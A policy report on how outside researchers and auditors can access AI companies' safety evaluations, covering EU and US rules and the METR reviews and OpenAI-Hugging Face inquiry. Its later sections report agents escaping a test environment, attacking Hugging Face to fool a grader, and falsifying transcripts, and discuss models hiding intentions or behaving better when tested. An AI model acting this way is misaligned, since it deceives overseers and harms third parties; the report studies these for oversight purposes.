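The Code often requires what is "appropriate" without specifying what that means for a particular evaluator. Its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what companies already accept as the best way to handle a risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

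Charnock and colleagues tried to make this concrete in January 2026. They surveyed published evaluation reports, standards and research, and sorted access into three components: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combined these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched each to one of the Code's standards. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1: "best practice" | AL2 adds: "state of the art" | AL3 adds: "more innovative" |
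|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; versions from different stages of training; a version without refusal training; chains of thought; safety filters on or off | Some grey-box access: retraining on the evaluator's own data, probabilities behind each output, filter responses | White-box access: full view of internal activity, retraining towards the evaluator's own objective, direct access to filters |
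| Internal evaluations | The company's assertions about its test runs, including conflicting results | Detailed description of the methods behind reported results | Full internal reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Training data | Topics and sources excluded, risky topics included, intended behaviour | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the company selected and filtered the data |
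| Deployment | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and output settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

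AL1 might suit a small update or a low-risk model. AL2 is for a significant jump in capabilities, and AL3 is for a larger jump or when the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation.

The row on internal evaluations matters most to anyone who wants to check a company's account of its own tests. An AL1 evaluator gets little more than the company's assurance, such as the attestation OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An AL2 evaluator learns how the company ran its tests. An AL3 evaluator can also read the full reports and transcripts and see whether a low score reflected inability, a refusal or a badly designed test. Only AL3 evaluators see the rules on which employees can use a model internally, which matter if the concern is misuse inside the company.

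Because transcripts can contain hazardous details, the paper suggests redacting passages not essential to the results and sharing the riskiest reports only with evaluators who have strong security.

Still, the match with the Code relies heavily on what companies already do. AL2 counts as the state of the art partly because it has precedents. OpenAI has let outsiders retrain its models on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers in the UK and the US details of their safeguards. White-box access is at AL3 because no external evaluator was known to have tried it on a closed model. This is a reasonable way to read the Code's definitions, but it means that companies can keep a form of access out of the accepted standard by never offering it. Conversely, if one company shares its transcripts, it becomes harder for the others to call this experimental.

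Practice also falls short of the lowest level in at least one respect, since external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week rather than 20 business days. The authors still think AL2 is "clearly within reach". They concede that they saw only public information about current arrangements, so companies may privately give more or less access than the levels suggest. They also concede that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires.

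A company can offer different levels in different rows. A vetted researcher who wants to read assessment data needs AL3 information but could manage without access to the model. Without that access, the researcher cannot steal weights or misuse an unsafeguarded version, though they could still leak a secret or a dangerous detail. The paper's security case against AL3 is therefore weaker for a researcher who only reads the data than for one who gets the full AL3 package.

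### No formal proposal for an AI Act version of Article 40

There is no known formal proposal to add a researcher-access clause to the AI Act or its implementing rules, though one of Parliament's many amendments to the original bill may have contained one. When the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter published it, they said the EU also needed regular updates, more staff, a channel for whistleblowers, a unit to monitor new developments and more international work, but they did not ask for researcher access.

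The nearest proposal is in Uuk's April 2026 comments on the draft implementing regulation. Uuk recommended that the Commission publish a summary after each evaluation, redacted to protect trade secrets but detailed enough for the public to understand what the Commission tested and found. Uuk also recommended a formal way for civil society groups, independent researchers and businesses that build on a model to submit evidence during enforcement proceedings, as interested third parties can in EU competition cases. Uuk argued that Parliament, the media and civil society cannot oversee enforcement they know nothing about.

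Neither recommendation would give researchers access to a company's files. The virologists could send the Commission their own test results and later read a summary of the official ones, but they could not compare the two in detail. The final regulation's provisions on evaluations and proceedings include neither idea. The regulation does require appointed experts to declare their interests, as Uuk had also asked. It also gives a business that complained about a model, but not researchers, the right to give its views before the Commission closes the case.

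Pierri and colleagues looked to the DSA instead, but access under the DSA depends on how many users a service has, not on how dangerous the model is.

No one has published objections to a researcher-access clause because no one has proposed one. The likely objections are those that Charnock and colleagues discuss for external evaluators, mainly leaks and the demands on companies' staff. The AI Office's capacity would be another problem. If it had to vet applicants as well as evaluate models, it could become a bottleneck like the Irish coordinator. It would have fewer companies to supervise than the coordinator does, but more dangerous material to assess.

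A clause would also have to amend or make an exception to Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and its appointed experts to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the Act.

The Commission already has a procedure for letting outsiders read confidential material. Under Article 8 of the implementing regulation, a company facing a possible fine can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the Commission's file, normally without redactions. They sign terms of disclosure, may have to read some documents on the Commission's premises, and cannot share the contents with anyone who has not signed, including the company that hired them. A researcher could work under similar terms but would need permission to publish conclusions, because the company's advisers may use what they read only in the proceedings and related court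 cases.

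## Laws and bills outside the EU: who would see the unredacted filings

American legislators have been more willing than the EU to let private outsiders read an AI company's unredacted files, provided the company hires them. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would open those files to auditors and licensed verifiers and give a few officials much of the same material. Researchers pursuing their own questions would get only the published version. Existing state laws give outsiders less access than the bill would.

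### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the results. They may cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow and keep the removed text for five years.

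No clause in California's act requires a company to send the unredacted text to an official or says who may read it. The attorney general, who enforces the act, could presumably demand it in an investigation, but otherwise it stays with the company. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports of serious incidents and confidential periodic summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The state's public records law doesn't apply to either, so a researcher cannot get them with a records request. An agency can hardly create a right of access that the statute leaves out, though Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the act to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

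Some events never produce a filing. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The act defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes a similar limit in the state laws. The federal draft it compares them with did not require actual harm, such as a death or loss of property, before an incident counted. The FRONTIER Act does not require actual harm either, and it lists any loss of control over a model as an incident, which probably covers the Hugging Face breach.

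New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have given officials more information than California's law does. Developers would have had to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate them, and to show their safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that rebuilt it largely on California's model. Companies will have to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

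Neither state lets a researcher apply to see anything. Even New York's original replication clause gave no third party a right to the records.

### The FRONTIER Act, from filing to reader

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they did so on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, and the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees.

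The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The heaviest fall on "very large" developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The regulator could raise all these thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to build a dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the bill.

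Suppose a very large developer tests its model with 200 questions about making a known virus. Before releasing the model, it would have to publish a report that includes each assessment of catastrophic risk and the results. It might redact the danger threshold and the description of its safeguards, on much the same grounds as in California. But here it would also have to send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would then learn the threshold. The report might still be only a summary, in which case the company would keep the 200 marks and the transcripts until someone with the right to see them asked for them.

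| Material | Who could read it unredacted | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework and model reports | Under Secretary, automatically; auditors and verifiers | Redacted text, with a reason for each cut |
| Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Under Secretary's staff with a specific need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | Nothing directly; Congress and the President get yearly anonymised figures on incidents |
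| Verifier's assessment report | Under Secretary, automatically; US Attorney General on request | Summary and redacted report |
| Records supporting that report | The verifier; Under Secretary and US Attorney General on request | Nothing |

The bill provides for two kinds of private reader. An auditor visits every large developer once a year to check whether it followed its own framework. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, works continuously with a very large developer and judges whether the framework is good enough. The verifier needs a licence from the Under Secretary and reports at least every six months. The virus test would be relevant to both, but only the verifier would have to say whether 200 questions and the chosen threshold amount to adequate protection.

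Auditors and verifiers could both see unredacted records and talk to staff, as far as their work reasonably requires. The company could make an auditor read the records on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. Its rules for verifiers would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and a verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. That disclosure requirement is a good one, and the EU's delegated act has no equivalent for vetted researchers. But the company would write the terms of access itself, while under the DSA the coordinator sets them.

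The company would also choose and pay both readers, but the bill includes rules meant to keep them honest. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the audit's results. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if it stopped being independent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether enough independent verifiers existed.

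The government would learn of bad findings more reliably than the public would. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the verifier would have no stated right to publish anything itself.

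If a redaction in a verifier's report looked excessive, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary could read the full report privately and would have to rule within 30 days. A researcher who suspected that a company had hidden an embarrassing result could only ask one of these attorneys general to request a review.

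A request under the federal Freedom of Information Act would not help much either. The bill exempts the verifier's reports, and the supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary, from the Act. The exemption does not mention the unredacted copies of the company's own model reports, but a request for those would probably fail too, because existing law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

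### Where a researcher might still get in

The bill as introduced has no application route for outside researchers. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) covers all nine sections and mentions no such route. A virologist who wanted to see the unredacted filings would have to use a clause written for another purpose.

Researchers would most likely get access through subcontracting. A verifier could hand part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, and a university virology lab would be an obvious choice for the virus test. The lab would then have all the verifier's obligations, including confidentiality, and could see the transcripts it needed for its share of the work. Like an expert whom the European Commission appoints under the AI Act, it could not choose the question and would have no stated right to publish.

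The lab could also apply for its own licence, as any organisation may. The Under Secretary would judge its methods, staff and independence, somewhat as a coordinator judges an applicant under the DSA. But a licensed organisation sees no files until a developer retains it, and a developer with several licensed verifiers to choose from has little reason to pick a lab known for papers that developers find awkward.

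The bill addresses replication only by the government. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. An outside group that doubted the company's virus result could urge the Under Secretary to order one. It could also use the confidential channel for reporting safety incidents, which is open to the public. The Under Secretary must review developers' submissions to that channel but only "may" review those from the public.

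### The bills of late 2026

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and there were two competing proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

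The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined it. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute as targets in their summary. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could still give researchers a right of access that Congress had left out.

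The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model and would leave the testing to independent verifiers. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" to evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency. Such monitors would know far more than a visiting researcher. They would also have a standing job inside the company, while a researcher would be there only to study one question and write a paper on it.

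The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest in putting government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency. Rep. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, welcomes "an outside set of eyes", by which she seems to mean evaluators. The announcement does not mention academics who apply for access.

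Hashim and colleagues also describe no researcher route in any of the three bills, though they compare the bills on who tests the models and who can stop them. If the SAFE AI Act worked as planned, officials would no longer depend on what the company chose to send, which would weaken one argument for such a route. It would weaken the argument about staff less, because an evaluator who has to clear the next model before its release date will rarely have time to re-examine last year's virus test.

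Some external safety auditors may be in place before any of these bills passes, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them.

### Earlier attempts: platforms in the United States, Canada and Britain

Legislators outside the EU have already proposed vetted access to social media data. The closest American bill is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Sen. Chris Coons and colleagues from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations would have sent proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF). If the NSF approved a project, the platform would have had to supply the data under privacy and security safeguards, with the Federal Trade Commission responsible for enforcement. The bill would also have protected researchers and journalists who collected public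 data responsibly. Neither version reached a Senate floor vote.

The NSF, as a science funder, might have been easier to convince than the Irish regulator, which rejected security practices that had satisfied the Dutch TikTok team's research funders. It would certainly know how to judge a research design. But it has less experience of being sued by companies whose data it hands out, so it might have become just as cautious after the first lawsuit.

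Canada's Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act of February 2024, had a better solution to the problem of requesting data you cannot see. Social media services would have had to file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, with an inventory of the data used to prepare it. The commission could have accredited people who did research, education or advocacy on online harms and let them read the inventories. An accredited researcher could then have asked the commission to order a service to hand over data listed in its inventory.

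The inventory resembles the DSA's data catalogue, which the platform also writes, but C-63 tied the inventory to the company's own safety plan. A company that claimed in the plan to have reduced a risk would have had to list the data behind the claim. The AI equivalent would be a list of every test that a company relied on when it declared a model safe enough to release, with the protocol and results available on application. No AI bill described here requires such a list.

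C-63 never became law because the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. The next government said later that year that it would take a fresh look at online harms.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. No such regulations are publicly known to have been made, and until they are, researchers cannot apply for access under the Act. The government must first consult several parties, including Ofcom, the communications regulator. In July 2025 Ofcom set out three options: clarify the existing rules, create new duties with a regulator to enforce them, or set up an independent intermediary to manage access.

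Even then, it would only partly cover AI companies. It applies to services under the Online Safety Act, such as social networks and search engines, so, like the DSA, it would probably leave out tests of a chatbot's underlying model even where it covers the chatbot.

### What advocates have asked for, and what a clause would need

No academic or civil-society group is known to have drafted a law that would open AI safety filings to accredited researchers who apply. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a similar role for independent experts, but it doesn't create a right to apply. Most advocates have focused on auditors. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others in a letter to US Senate leaders. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models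 can do, and called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that Congress add a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The safe harbor would legally protect people who test a deployed product in good faith. FAS complained that companies test their models before release and then neglect them as the product changes. This protection would help a virologist who wants to question the model, but it would not give her access to the company's transcripts.

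The FRONTIER Act's provisions on verifiers are therefore the most detailed non-European text to start from, and they already contain several of the parts a researcher clause would need:

- **Vetting.** The Under Secretary would have rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could convene expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences. The same panels could judge research applications.
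- **Something to read.** Very large developers and verifiers would have to keep unredacted assessment reports and the supporting materials for at least five years.
- **Terms of access.** The "narrowly tailored" standard for security rules could apply to researchers, as could the duty to disclose limits on access.
- **Disputes.** The Under Secretary could already review redactions in private.

Researchers would still need the right to propose their own question, an order requiring the company to answer it, and permission to publish, which together distinguish a vetted researcher from a contractor. Congress would also have to loosen the rule that restricts incident and internal-risk reports to staff with a specific need to know.

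The companies' main objection would again be secrecy. Goyal and colleagues add that even ordinary queries can help someone copy a model or get round its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection, because it already accepts the risk for auditors, verifiers and their subcontractors. If a university lab can safely read transcripts as a subcontractor, it is hard to see why the same lab, under the same rules, would be a danger when it chooses its own research question. A better objection is the number of readers. A developer might deal with one verifier and a handful of specialists, but an open application route could bring dozens of projects, each with new people to supervise and another chance of a leak. A yearly limit on projects would reduce that problem but would mean turning away good applicants.

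A company might also offer auditors more test data or computing power in exchange for less access to its systems. Goyal and colleagues tested whether such trades work. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and its access to the model's internals. When the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped the auditor more than access to the internals did. But access to the model's internal layers was decisive when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input.

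That second case is closer to the worry that a published safety filing might not match what the model did. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, not frontier models, and it measured access to a model's internals. The paper suggests extending the method to documents and logs but does not do so. Still, it gives lawmakers a reason to be suspicious if a company offers unlimited queries in place of its records.

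The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking experts for comments on their text in late November, so they could still add a researcher clause. Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

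## Outside reviews of one report or one incident

No AI law yet lets researchers apply to read a company's unredacted safety files, but a few outsiders have read some by invitation. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between August 2025 and May 2026. In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In both cases the outsiders worked on terms the company had agreed to, and those terms shaped what they could see and publish.

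### METR's pilot review, 2025

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, helps to cause a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. It concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

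According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received redacted and unredacted versions of the report, along with a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. The METR team also saw sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. This was far more than the public got, though the test data were only a sample and not a full set of transcripts.

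METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company had not trained the model to hide an ability. METR cannot publish the answers. To test them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers, but one interview is weak evidence that they are accurate.

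The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published more about the problem in the documentation for another model. Without METR's question, the public report would probably have contained the mistake.

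The correction was directly relevant to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims "instinctually", without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR still considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

Anthropic asked METR to judge the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any affected METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR found them reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. But it asked for a summary of the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some information about what it had shared.

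Anthropic checked METR's review before publication because of a non-disclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR says both sides understood this check as a way to prevent leaks, not as a chance to approve the conclusions.

### The 2026 reviews

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts all five cuts, with two quibbles. The public safety cut also protected the company's operational security, and METR thought the label should have said so. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

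METR again agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it weaker than Anthropic did. Opus 4.6 might recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make the behavioural test results less reassuring. METR also said that its confidence depended partly on the model already having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Some of what METR disclosed came from private correspondence with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's tests measured whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that this test had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than the published score indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. An outsider with only the published score could not have known about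 the test's problems.

The third review covered one section of Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

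METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have counted as evidence of safety. The survey's title and framing may also have nudged people towards low estimates. Five employees initially gave more worrying answers, as Anthropic had already disclosed elsewhere, and the company followed up with them. It then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic believed this person had been answering a different question, but it still counted the missing answer as a no.

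In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests of the model. The criticism of the report is the clearest case of METR publishing a finding that Anthropic would not have liked.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one of the report as first received and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. This is better than the pilot, where Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publication and readers saw only METR's comments on the improved text. METR's list in the pilot shrank from 23 issues to 12 by the final version, partly because of these fixes.

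The reviews have two gaps that matter to anyone checking a danger verdict. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. It also did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out evidence that it had shared only in private. Readers of the public version can see where text was redacted, but they cannot tell when evidence was never included.

The written terms of publication were also stricter than METR's account of the pilot suggests. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto, and it affected the text only once, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR says it wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

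### What Anthropic now promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular public reviews of its risk reports by outsiders. It promises a review only when a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
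- Its public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a "very high bar". The condition also concerns only AI research. If Anthropic redacted a worrying result about viruses from a report on a less capable model, the policy would not require it to show the result to any outside reviewer.

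Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of policy changes). This gives someone other than the company's executives a say. However, the Trust can ask for a private review, whose findings the public might never see.

When a full review takes place, the terms are good. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. They receive the whole report, except for anything that the law requires Anthropic to remove or that it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Reviews under this procedure are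 therefore not subject to the general veto that METR had accepted a few months earlier.

Anthropic has not limited itself to the minimum. In an April 2026 document on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, it said it would show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. But the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted with disapproval that the Trust had not requested an external review when Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report. That report did come with the review by Anthropic's own model, which could read internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code to write it, according to The Next Web. METR does not describe having similar freedom to search the company's systems.

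### The Hugging Face inquiry

The breach happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Four weeks later they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes the terms of their access unusually frankly.

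Goyal and colleagues use the inquiry to show how little authority outside investigators have. They stress that it lasted six days, covered seven agreed questions, gave investigators no access to the main model and let OpenAI redact anything non-public. All of this is accurate, but the details make some limits look milder and others worse.

**Time and data.** OpenAI and the investigators originally planned for two days. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. To check that this set was reasonably complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their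 data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI was more generous than the figure of six days suggests, although it had no obligation to invite the investigators back.

The investigators could not send prompts to the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. Without access to the model, nobody outside OpenAI could test whether it would do the same again or do something worse.

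Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. They covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. That was a fair question, and the answer was partly yes, because many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was also convenient for OpenAI, because it directed some of the attention to the test, which the company was using but had not designed alone.

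The parties left out the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI, such as whether its safeguards had worked, how far the breach went and whether its own investigation was sound. OpenAI also set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry therefore could not examine how agents began using unauthorised message boards during training, which OpenAI said in a conference talk had been happening since May.

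**Redactions.** OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they wrote that it had not.

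OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. In a footnote, they acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

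### What the inquiry added

Before the report, people believed that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators counted about 700 attackers among the roughly 1,200 agents that had found the message board. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader of their hacking test worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

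Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials. This is a problem for any scheme that gives researchers transcripts as evidence, because a transcript that a company hands over honestly and in full may still misrepresent what the model did.

The investigators' method has a similar weakness. They had more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident on a smaller scale. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

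OpenAI published its own report on the same day, saying that the outside inquiry had informed its analysis and that it had also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings. This makes it hard to tell how much the public learned from the investigators and how much OpenAI would have disclosed anyway. OpenAI itself made the most damaging admissions about its conduct. Its agents had broken out of test environments before, and it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It discovered the breach only a week later, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

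The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent". They were free to give their own opinions elsewhere, and in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

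METR has said that a thorough investigation needs more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour among the requirements. METR also sees a place for narrower inquiries that establish basic facts quickly, which fairly describes this one.

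### How these terms differ from the DSA's

| | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Hugging Face inquiry | Vetted access under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | Anthropic | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | Researchers apply; a coordinator approves them |
| Who set the questions? | Anthropic set the topics; METR asked follow-up questions | Both sides agreed on seven; OpenAI set the dates | The researchers, within the DSA's purposes |
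| Who decided on redactions? | Anthropic, for its report and for secrets in METR's review | OpenAI | The coordinator rules on the data and terms; Article 40 gives the platform no right to edit the paper |
| What recourse existed? | No outside appeal; METR could disclose that redactions had occurred | No outside appeal; the investigators could say whether important cuts remained unexplained | A new application or national courts for researchers; Commission enforcement against platforms |

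The biggest difference is in the questions outsiders could ask. A researcher with a DSA-style right could have asked OpenAI for the records from May, or for the warnings its staff missed. If OpenAI had objected on grounds of secrecy, a coordinator would have ruled on the objection. In the actual inquiry, the investigators could ask for more data within the agreed scope, and OpenAI decided whether to supply it.

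A company that chooses its reviewers also gains influence that lasts beyond a single report. METR will probably want to work with OpenAI and Anthropic again, and its footnote shows that it had this in mind while writing. A vetted researcher doesn't need the platform's goodwill to get its data.

But the voluntary reviews were much faster. The Hugging Face inquiry took four weeks from agreement to publication, and METR's reviews took between about four and ten weeks. Under the DSA, coordinators have 80 working days just to decide on an application, and they had not approved any by mid-September 2026. The DSA's written rules offer better protection, but by then METR had read confidential files and published its opinion of them.

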